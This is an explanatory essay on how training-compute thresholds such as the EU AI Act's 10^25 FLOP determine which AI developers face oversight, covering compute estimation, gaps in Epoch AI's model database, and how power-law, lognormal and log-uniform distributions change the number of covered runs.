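# The size distribution of AI training runs and how many developers oversight must cover

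## Training compute and why laws use it to decide whom to oversee

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Lawmakers in several jurisdictions use it to decide which developers their rules on the most capable AI cover. A company that trains a model with more than a set amount of compute has extra duties, such as notifying the authorities, testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act sets this threshold at 10^25 operations.

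A regulator who enforces such a rule needs to know how many companies exceed the compute threshold. Officials can get to know five firms and examine their models one by one, but with fifty they need more staff or lighter checks, and the duties begin to fall on firms with much smaller budgets. The number can change from year to year even if the law does not, because it depends on how many organisations train models at each scale.

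### Measuring a training run

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. This total is different from FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at full speed, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that speed, a single chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is why developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

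Training runs vary so widely in size that researchers compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 120 times as much, or two orders of magnitude more.

A training run is one continuous effort to train a model. For a language model, most of the work is normally pre-training, when the model learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of examples. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the "large pre-training run" as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it. Post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions or sharpens particular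 skills, comes afterward and does not count here as a new run.

Researchers disagree on whether the compute spent on post-training belongs in the total. Heim and Koessler would leave it out. In the cases they knew, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to pre-training compute and at most about 14%, apart from one small robotics model, and developers fine-tune so often that re-measuring compute each time would be a burden. The AI Act's recitals instead add up the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The choice matters more than it did in 2024. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. A model just below a legal threshold after pre-training can therefore cross it during post-training.

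Outsiders can estimate the compute of a pre-training run from two numbers. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, written N. The other is the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the developer trains it, written D. The estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To process one token, the computer uses each of the model's N parameters in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D training tokens. The estimate leaves out some smaller terms, including one that grows with the length of text the model reads at once.

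For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the total that Meta published. The formula also works for GPT-3, where 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give 3.15 × 10^23, within 1% of the published number.

A second method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the speed they actually reach and the time they run. Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each running at about 400 trillion operations per second, or 41% of its rated speed. At that rate, the whole run would take about 67 days of uninterrupted computing. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask developers for both estimates, because a large gap between them points to a mistake or a false report.

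For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any given token, N in the formula should include only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters in total but 13 billion active, trained on 17 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters gives an estimate of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. Using all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the threshold.

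Smaller errors matter less. The compute of leading runs was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, so a 20% overestimate equals about seven weeks of growth. They conclude that the exact method is not critical. This is truer when describing the whole field than when assessing a company whose run ends close to the threshold.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Laws use training compute mainly because it goes together with capability. Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. The loss fell smoothly as compute rose over many orders of magnitude. When the developer divides compute well between model size and data, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. Researchers call this kind of relationship a scaling law.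 This one is a power law between compute and performance, and it can't be used to infer how many large runs there are. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if misused and will have more people relying on it.

Each step in that chain holds only loosely, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning and the compute used while a model is answering have since become more important. The case for using training compute depends at least as much on practical advantages that better proxies lack as on its connection to risk.

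Training compute is a single number that is easy to calculate. The European Commission gives this as its reason for using compute to help decide what counts as a general-purpose model at all, since one threshold replaces separate thresholds for model size and quantity of data. Capability tests measure danger more directly, but researchers dispute how to run them, and a developer can tune a model to do badly on a particular test. A developer can also cut compute to stay below a threshold, but with the same methods this produces a weaker model.

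Developers also know early how much compute a training run will use. Meta's engineers fixed a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, then fitted a scaling law to small models and extrapolated to decide what to build. This gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what they eventually used. The European Commission relies on such planning when it tells providers to estimate their compute before the large pre-training run starts, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. Erben and colleagues think developers can typically be sure whether they will exceed the threshold one to three weeks before the final run begins. A regulator can then require safeguards during training, such as protection against theft of the model. By contrast, nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before release. *NeurIPS should lead scientific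 consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that usage statistics may measure risk well but are hard to collect, while compute is easy to measure but may be a poor proxy for risk.

Training compute also tracks spending, so the height of a compute threshold affects how many companies a law covers. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million at 2024 prices, and for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million. Their figures exclude staff and earlier experiments, and rest on what they call a rather optimistic assumption about chip rental prices. A high threshold therefore spares universities and most start-ups without a separate exemption. This protection weakens as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years.

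Finally, large-scale computing leaves physical traces. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and a data centre, and a few firms dominate key steps in making the chips. A regulator could therefore, in principle, check a developer's figures against the records of the company that rents out the machines. Regulators still rely on what developers report, however. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the jurisdictions it examined had set up an independent technical way to confirm reported compute or find undisclosed runs.

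### A first filter

Training compute is a crude measure, but it is inexpensive and available early. Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should therefore work as an "initial filter" that picks out the models that deserve a closer look and leaves out the far larger number of others. Developers of the selected models would notify the regulator, evaluate what the models can do and assess the risks. The safeguards they must adopt should depend on the results. Some precautions, such as strong cybersecurity, can start at the threshold itself, provided the developer may drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) assigns compute the same role, alongside separate thresholds for capability and risk.

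The weaker the link between a measure and the harm, the lighter and more reversible the duties based on that measure should be. Other fields of law follow the same principle. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks it creates. Authorities use the user count to decide which platforms to examine, not as proof that a platform is dangerous. The AI Act also allows for mistakes, since a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold may try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, though the provider bears the burden of proof.

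Regulators choosing a compute threshold need to consider how many models it will cover. If it covers too few, they miss models that matter, and if it covers too many, closer scrutiny becomes a formality. Erben and colleagues suggest aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, partly because regulators have limited capacity to assess them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps the main public database of AI models, warns that authorities will have to either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

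### Runs, models and developers

Some figures in this debate are counts of training runs, others of released models and others of developers. Llama 3 shows how much these counts can differ.

To plan their largest model, Meta's engineers first trained a series of small ones, each in its own training run, with budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. The Llama Team listed ten models in the Llama 3 family. They come in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, each in a basic version and a version tuned to follow instructions, and the two smaller sizes appeared in two successive releases. By the 6ND estimate, training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Only the 405-billion-parameter run exceeded that threshold, so it covers one run, two of the ten listed models and one developer. A threshold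 of 10^23 FLOP would cover all ten models but still only one developer.

Legal definitions also change these counts. The European Commission treats whatever a provider does to its own model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, so the two versions of Llama 3.1 405B count as one model. The legal duties fall on the "provider", who develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company can therefore be a provider without training the model itself. A training run creates no provider under this definition if the resulting model never reaches that market, however large the run was.

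A regulator may need to count training runs, models or developers, depending on the task. Notices before training are filed for each run, capabilities are evaluated for each distinct model, and security inspections and staff interviews are carried out for each developer. The most widely quoted statistics are counts of models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* had identified over 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, the first of them GPT-4 in March 2023. Since one company can account for several of these models, the total cannot be used as the number of developers.

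The number of training runs a law covers depends on where it sets the compute threshold and how quickly runs become rarer as they get larger. Suppose 100 runs in a year exceed 10^23 FLOP. If they are spread evenly over the four orders of magnitude up to 10^27, with 25 in each, then 50 runs exceed 10^25 and 25 exceed 10^26. If instead the number of runs above a given size falls tenfold with each tenfold increase in size, only one run exceeds 10^25, and probably none exceeds 10^26. A law with a threshold of 10^25 would therefore cover fifty times as many runs in the first case as in the second. The number of developers to oversee also depends on how many runs each one carries out, since 50 runs could come from 50 companies or from five.

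## What the data on training runs contain and what they miss

Nearly all public research on how many training runs there are at each size draws on Epoch AI's database of AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, takes its model counts from this database. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) also uses it to forecast how many models will exceed legal thresholds. Because such studies share a source, they may agree only because they share its gaps.

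### Epoch AI's datasets

Epoch AI's database held 3,731 models by late November 2026, according to *Records*, Epoch's guide to its contents. Epoch publishes the full set and three overlapping subsets.

| Dataset | Which models it includes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| All models | Any documented model that learns from data | 3,731 |
| Notable | Models that meet at least one criterion of importance | 1,128 |
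| Large-scale | Models known or suspected to have used at least 10^23 FLOP | 521 |
| Frontier | Models in the top five by training compute at release | 138 |

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets out the criteria for a notable model. It needs one of the following:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a compute cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is higher
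- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a recognised task
- comparable historical importance, or some other claim to notability that Epoch's staff accept

Epoch AI recommends the notable models for statistical work. The full set is a less even sample because it also includes models that Epoch's staff come across in other projects, such as research on AI for biology. A cluster of small models in the data may therefore only reflect what Epoch was studying at the time.

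The definitions have also changed, so counts from different years are not always comparable. Kumar and Manning describe a requirement of 1,000 citations, whereas the current requirement is 5,000. In September 2025, Epoch AI still defined frontier models as the top ten.

At least 709 entries in Epoch's data are fine-tuned versions of another model, and Epoch's compute figure for each one includes the pre-training of its base model. Several entries above a threshold can therefore come from one large training run. Epoch removes these repeats when it makes forecasts. For example, it counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3.

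The biggest limitation is that only 1,429 of the 3,731 entries (38%) have a figure for training compute. Many of those figures are Epoch's own estimates.

### Three ways to estimate compute

If a developer publishes its training compute, Epoch AI uses that number. Otherwise, it prefers to count operations from the model's parameters and training data, as in the 6ND formula. If those details are missing, it estimates compute from the hardware and training time, which usually means guessing what share of the chips' rated speed the developer achieved. Epoch's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as the typical range for large runs.

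ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI, is one of Epoch's worked examples. OpenAI reported that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 days of computing on a single V100 chip, or the equivalent spread over many chips. Epoch assumed 16-bit arithmetic, at which a V100 can perform 125 trillion operations per second, and 30% of that speed in practice:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

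At 50% of rated speed, the estimate would be two-thirds higher. Other missing details can change an estimate more. The developers of MedBERT, a medical model, did not report the precision of their arithmetic, and Epoch thinks this alone could change the model's estimate fourfold.

For many closed models, neither calculation is possible, so Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute it knows. It reads off the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score on each curve and takes the median across all available benchmarks. Because better algorithms let newer models reach the same score with less compute, Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

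To check this method, Epoch AI held back the known compute of several models in turn and estimated it from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The test was small, with seven published estimates for six models.

Errors of this size can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch estimated 1.5 × 10^25 from the model's benchmark scores. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the estimate was 2.0 × 10^25. Both estimates are above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although both models were below it. Epoch's method correctly placed Llama 3.1 405B, the only model in the test that exceeded the threshold, above it.

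Epoch does not estimate training compute from benchmark scores for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they use extra compute while answering and their scores may reflect more than their training. It also declined to estimate Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro this way because that model came out later than the others, and improved algorithms would have made its training compute look larger than it was. Video models have no standard benchmarks. Epoch judged that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 were probably above 10^25 FLOP because users preferred their output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25, and because both companies had more computing resources.

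### Why errors raise the count

Epoch labels each record by how far off its estimate might be. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of about 31, each with 90% probability. Even if overestimates and underestimates are equally common, they tend to inflate the count of models above a threshold, because there are usually more models a little below the threshold than a little above it.

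Suppose the number of runs above a given size falls tenfold with each tenfold increase in size, and ten runs exceed 10^25 FLOP. About 30 runs then exceed a third of that threshold, and about three exceed three times the threshold. If half of all estimates are three times too high and the other half three times too low, the estimated count above 10^25 FLOP is half of 30 plus half of three, or about 17. The errors would cancel if runs were equally common in every order of magnitude around the threshold.

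More realistic errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. For a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size divides the number of larger runs by the same factor, the estimated count is then too high by a factor of:

exp(α²σ² / 2)

Here α measures how quickly the number of runs above a given size falls as that size increases. It is 1 if the number falls tenfold with each tenfold increase in size, and 0.5 if it falls about threefold. σ is the standard deviation of the error, in natural logarithms. Epoch's three labels give the following results if every estimate has the same label.

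| Label | Error, with 90% probability | Overcount if α = 1 | Overcount if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Up to 3× | 1.25× | 1.06× |
| Likely | Up to 10× | 2.7× | 1.3× |
| Speculative | Up to 31× | 8.8× | 1.7× |

The highest figures probably exaggerate the problem, because they are based on the assumptions that the same pattern continues far below the threshold and that Epoch ignores other evidence, such as whether a developer owns enough chips for a large run. Still, a count that includes many speculative estimates is much less reliable than one based on published parameters and data.

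In mid-2025, Epoch judged that 33 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but its estimates of their training compute varied widely in quality. It rated nine as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries had no number, only a judgement that the model was probably above the threshold. Of the 25 entries with a number, nine were below 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so those models would drop off the list if Epoch had overestimated their compute by a factor of two.

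Inflection-2.5 was one of the closest cases. Its developer said it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, or 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch still listed it at 10^25 FLOP because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model that reportedly used that much.

Epoch named 22 more models that it thought were below 10^25 FLOP but could not be sure about. Counting all of them would raise the total from 33 to 55. Removing the ten speculative entries from the original 33 would leave 23.

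### Missing smaller models

At lower levels of compute, the database leaves out many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP in May of that year. Of these, 156 met the criteria for notable models, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. An analysis limited to those 84 would miss about three-quarters of the 324, as well as any models that Epoch had not found.

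The criterion on cost explains part of this. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) puts the cost of a 10^23 FLOP run at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so many such runs fall short of the $1 million minimum and must qualify through citations, users or performance instead. The minimum also rises as leading models become more expensive. Epoch says the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and 1% of that is a few million. When a developer releases a model in several sizes, Epoch also favors the one with the most compute.

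Smaller models are harder to find. Rahman and colleagues examined leaderboards, searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for models with at least a billion parameters and over 100 downloads, and ran web searches in 15 languages. Searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, turned up many large models they had not known about. By April 2024 they had confirmed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP. They had also found another 86 that might be above it, but they lacked the details to confirm this. Coverage is best for language and vision models released since 2018, and probably worse for specialised areas such as audio.

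These omissions make the lower part of the distribution look flatter than it is. Epoch's broader counts in mid-2025 were 324 models above 10^23 and 33 above 10^25, a tenfold difference. Counting only models with specific estimates gives 84 and 25, a little over a threefold difference. This comparison is rough, because Epoch compiled the lists separately and for different purposes. But a government that relied on the narrower count when lowering its threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 could expect to cover about three times as many models and end up covering ten times as many.

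Kumar and Manning warn that, for this reason, their median forecasts are more likely to be too low than too high, especially for models far smaller than the leading ones. They divide each year's training compute among model size classes, each covering one order of magnitude. Each class has 10^k times the total compute of the class below it. In the recorded data k is about 1, so total compute rises about tenfold from one class to the next. Model size also rises tenfold, so each class contains about the same number of models.

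Lowering k adds smaller models. When k is 0.5, each class has about three times as many models as the class above it. Kumar and Manning tested values from 0.5 to 0.9 as a possible correction for missing models, but say it is unclear how large the correction should be.

### Delays and unreleased models

Epoch aims to add the most prominent models within days of release, but others can take months. The delay affects small models most, because a very expensive model counts as notable immediately, while a cheaper one may not qualify until it has enough citations or users. The most recent year in the data therefore tends to underrepresent small models, so Kumar and Manning left out 2024 when they fitted their model in early 2025.

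Delays in adding models to the database can also create false trends. The AI Index counted 95 notable models in 2025, fewer than the year before. But its copy of the database dates from 12 February 2026, only six weeks after the year ended, and Stanford HAI notes that Epoch keeps adding older models, so some of the decline may disappear. Epoch thinks that gaps in coverage explain most of the slight fall since 2021 in the number of notable models with known compute.

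Some models are missing from the database because their developers do not announce them, and Rahman and colleagues could not tell how many. They also found commercial products, such as Salesforce's EinsteinGPT, where outsiders could not tell whether the company had trained its own model or was using someone else's.

Financial records offer some evidence about this hidden work. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on compute for research and development in filings for their January 2026 share listings in Hong Kong. Epoch AI compared this spending with the cost of their final training runs. The difference includes experiments and any unreleased models, but the number of runs cannot be determined from total spending.

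How much unreleased models matter depends on the law. They make little difference to the number of providers covered by the EU's AI Act, which applies to models on the EU market. A rule requiring developers to report every large run before it starts would cover many unreleased models.

### Leading models without estimates

The compute of the largest models has become harder to estimate since early 2025. According to the AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the whole industry as opaque about training compute. Epoch's mid-2025 list had no figures for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, it gave a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25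 to 2 × 10^26.

The gap is larger for models released in 2026. In September 2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's data was still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, estimated at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would use around 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Unless that growth has stopped, few if any of the leading 2026 models have a published compute estimate.

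Companies rarely reveal enough to fill the gap. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips, as reported in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. At the speed Meta achieved with H100 chips for Llama 3.1, 100,000 chips would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. OpenAI used newer, faster Blackwell chips, so the total could well be higher than Grok 4's. But the range of possible totals is wide because the length of the run and the speed the chips reached are unknown.

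These gaps remove models from the top of the distribution. In the published figures, the largest run seems to have stopped growing in 2025, and the figures probably undercount runs above 10^26 FLOP. If regulators defined a threshold as a fraction of the largest run to date and had only public estimates, they would probably set it too low and cover more models than they intended.

Even models that anyone can download may come without the details needed to estimate their training compute. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, compares that model with others by training compute, but it had to assume that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models used the same 36 trillion training tokens as the earlier Qwen3. For some other models, its figures cover only one stage of training.

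Researchers have begun to infer the size of closed models from how much the models have memorised. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. Storing facts takes parameters, so a model that answers more questions correctly is probably larger. When Li checked the method on 93 models of known size, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% prediction interval extended about threefold in either direction. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tested how well models had memorised well-known texts and derived minimum sizes from the results.

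Estimating training compute from a parameter count also requires the number of training tokens. In mixture-of-experts models, training compute depends on the active parameters, but Li found that factual knowledge tracks total parameters more closely. Using the total to estimate compute would make the figure for Trinity Large about 30 times too high.

Estimates for whole companies are another partial substitute for data on individual runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. A company's total capacity limits how large a run it could carry out in a given time, but the same chips could train one very large model or several smaller ones.

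## Power law, lognormal or neither: the shape of the distribution

The gaps in the data would matter less if researchers knew the shape of the distribution. A regulator could then count the largest runs, which are the easiest to find, and calculate the number of smaller ones. The main candidates are the power law, the lognormal and the log-uniform. Even when they give the same number of runs above 10^25 FLOP, their numbers for runs above 10^23 FLOP can differ by a large factor.

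### Three candidate shapes

In a power law, or Pareto distribution, if N₀ runs exceed some reference size T₀, the number above a threshold T is:

N(T) = N₀ × (T₀ / T)^α

A smaller α means more of the runs are very large. Economists call the case α = 1 Zipf's law. In the 1890s, the economist Vilfredo Pareto found that the highest incomes and fortunes follow a power law (Gabaix, 2008, *Power Laws in Economics and Finance*).

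In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the run sizes follow a bell curve. With N runs in total, the number above T is:

N(T) = N × [1 − Φ((log₁₀ T − log₁₀ median) / σ)]

Here σ is the standard deviation in orders of magnitude, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre.

A log-uniform distribution has the same number of runs, n, in every order of magnitude up to a maximum size M. For any threshold below M, the number of larger runs is:

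N(T) = n × log₁₀(M / T)

How many runs a lower threshold adds depends on the shape of the distribution. Each tenfold cut multiplies the number of runs covered by a constant factor under a power law and adds a constant number of runs under a log-uniform distribution. Under a lognormal, the first cuts multiply the number covered several times over, but later cuts add little because few runs lie far below the median.

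### A worked comparison

Suppose developers carry out 100 runs in a year, with a median of 10^24 FLOP and a lognormal spread of one order of magnitude. The threshold of 10^25 is then one standard deviation above the centre, and about 16 runs exceed it. The threshold of 10^26 is two standard deviations above, and about 2.3 runs exceed it. (A fraction of a run is an average over many such years.)

A power law or a log-uniform distribution would also fit those two counts exactly. The power law would have α = 0.84, because the count falls sevenfold between the thresholds. The log-uniform distribution would have 13.6 runs per order of magnitude, because the count falls by 13.6 runs, and a maximum of about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

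| Threshold (FLOP) | Lognormal | Power law | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 84 | 770 | 43 |
| 10^24 | 50 | 111 | 29 |
| 10^25 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 10^26 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10^27 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0 |

Between the two known counts, the choice of shape makes little difference. Halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, at 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the three curves give between six and nine runs. The curves differ much more at 10^23 FLOP, two orders of magnitude below the higher of the two EU-style thresholds, where the power law gives nine times as many runs as the lognormal and 18 times as many as the log-uniform. Public databases also miss the most models in this lower range, so the data are least able to show which curve is right there.

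The three shapes also give different predictions above the known counts. If the distribution stayed the same every year, a run above 10^27 FLOP would occur about once in seven years under the lognormal, once in three under the power law and never under the log-uniform. In practice the whole distribution moves upward, so a threshold that is above nearly all runs one year can soon be in the middle of them.

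### What could produce each shape

Economists have studied the same shapes in the sizes of companies and cities for almost a century, and their explanations suggest which shape to expect for training runs.

Proportional random growth produces a lognormal distribution. Suppose the size of each developer's next run is the size of its last one multiplied by a random factor that does not depend on that size. The logarithm of run size is then a sum of many independent random steps, which tends toward a bell curve. Robert Gibrat made this observation about companies in 1931. Gabaix points out that the distribution never stabilizes, because every step adds to the spread. If the yearly factor varied by about a factor of two in either direction, the spread would reach one order of magnitude after 11 years and keep widening.

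A small change to the process turns the lognormal into a power law. One version adds a floor below which no company can shrink. If the floor is a tenth of the average size, α settles at about 1.1. In another version, new companies keep entering. *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* (2017) credits Simon and Bonini with observing in 1958 that proportional growth, together with exponential growth in the number of firms, can produce a power law among the largest. In a related "rich-get-richer" process, new customers or residents go to existing firms or cities in proportion to their size. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* ranks this process as one of the two most important explanations of power laws.

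The simplest model with new entrants, which Steindl published in 1965, also gives a rough prediction for AI. Companies enter at a fixed size and then grow at a rate γ, while the number of companies grows at a rate ν. The oldest companies are the largest, and sizes follow a power law with α = ν/γ. Epoch AI finds that the compute of the largest runs has grown 4.6-fold a year and the number of notable models with known compute by 18% a year. If the number of developers also grew by 18% a year and every developer's runs grew 4.6-fold, α would be ln(1.18)/ln(4.6), or about 0.11, and the distribution would be almost log-uniform. The model is too simple for AI in at least one respect. Kumar and Manning name xAI, Inflection and Mistral as relative newcomers, and all three soon trained models near the frontier instead of starting small.

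A power law could also arise without any growth process, if training budgets follow company size. *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed* (Axtell, 2001) found α close to 1 for American companies, measured by either employees or revenue. According to Gabaix, if a quantity is proportional to firm size raised to the power b, its exponent is the firms' exponent divided by b. If every company spent the same share of its revenue on one training run, α for runs would therefore be about 1. If spending rose with the square of revenue, α would be about 0.5.

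The distribution of recorded runs is much flatter than it would be if training budgets were proportional to company revenue. Even Epoch's broad counts from mid-2025 fall only tenfold between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to α = 0.5, whereas budgets proportional to revenue would have produced a hundredfold fall. Company size predicts run size poorly because most large companies train no large models, and start-ups can raise far more money for training than they earn.

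A ceiling on spending produces the third shape, or something close to it. A power law with α of 1 or less has an infinite average, so it can't hold for training runs of every size. The largest developer eventually runs out of chips, electricity or money. If α is also close to zero, the distribution below that ceiling is nearly log-uniform. Steady growth also produces a log-uniform distribution. A developer whose runs grow fivefold a year takes about 17 months to pass through each order of magnitude, whether it starts at 10^21 or 10^25 FLOP. If it trains the same number of models each year, its past runs are spread evenly over the orders of magnitude up to its latest.

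### How compute divides among runs of different sizes

Kumar and Manning decided against fitting a standard distribution to the historical data because they could not tell which one, if any, fit well. Instead, they used 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023 to look at how each year's compute was divided among runs of different sizes.

They first expressed the size of each run as a fraction, m, of the largest run that year. They then added up the compute of all runs of size m or smaller and divided by the year's total. On logarithmic axes, the resulting points lie close to a straight line in every year. The line has to pass through the point where m = 1 and the share is 100%, because all runs together use all the compute. The share of compute in runs up to relative size m is therefore:

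A(m) = m^k

The slope k was between 0.9 and 1.1 in the years examined. At k = 1, the runs that are at most a tenth the size of the largest run together use a tenth of the total compute.

This rule about compute also determines the number of runs. Let M be the size of the largest run and s the largest-run share, so that the year's total compute is M/s. Runs with relative sizes between m and m + dm together use (M/s) × k × m^(k−1) × dm. Each of them uses mM. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives their number:

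(k/s) × m^(k−2) × dm

The range of sizes within an order of magnitude grows in proportion to m, so the number of runs per order of magnitude is proportional to m^(k−1). When k = 1, each order of magnitude contains the same number of runs, which is the log-uniform distribution. When k is below 1, smaller runs are more common, and run sizes follow a power law with α = 1 − k that ends at M. Kumar and Manning's range corresponds to values of α from 0.1 to −0.1, where negative values mean runs become slightly more common as size increases.

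For k = 1, adding up the runs between T and M gives a short formula for the number of runs above a threshold in one year:

N(T) = ln(M / T) / s

The formula can be checked against the records for 2023. The largest run was Google's Gemini Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and all recorded runs totaled 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, so s, the largest run's share, was 37%. The formula gives 4.3 runs above 10^25 FLOP, 10.6 above 10^24 and 16.8 above 10^23. Based on Kumar and Manning's running totals, the numbers of new models above those thresholds that year were 4, 11 and 25.

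The formula matches the counts closely at the two higher thresholds, although the test is not independent because s comes from the same records. At 10^23 FLOP the formula is a third too low. Chance could explain some of the shortfall, since a gap of eight is about two standard deviations for an expected count of 17. A k of about 0.8 would fit all three counts reasonably well, giving about 4, 13 and 27. Because the database omits many models near 10^23 FLOP, the true k for all models is probably lower still.

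### Why the largest run's share matters so much

The formula's result depends heavily on s. Kumar and Manning illustrate this with an imaginary year in which developers spend 10^30 FLOP on training. If the largest run takes half of that compute, they find about five runs in each order of magnitude, compared with 4.6 from the formula. If the largest run takes 5%, they find about 56, compared with 46. Their figures are higher because they divide the compute in each order of magnitude by the geometric mean of that range's upper and lower limits, which is smaller than the average run.

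The number of runs above a threshold is sensitive to the largest run's share of compute because a year's compute is a fixed budget. When that share is small, most of the remaining compute goes to other runs of similar size. The share was mostly between 10% and 50% in the historical data, so two years with the same largest run could differ fivefold in the number of runs above the threshold.

The value of k matters much less near the top and much more further down. The general formula, for any k other than 1, is:

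N(T) = k / (s × (1 − k)) × [(M / T)^(1−k) − 1]

The table applies both formulas with s = 20%. This is close to the share implied by Epoch AI's median projection, in which all runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest run.

| k | α = 1 − k | Runs within 1 order of magnitude of the largest | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 11 | 45 | 153 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 12 | 26 | 45 |
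| 1.0 | 0 | 12 | 23 | 35 |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | 11 | 20 | 27 |

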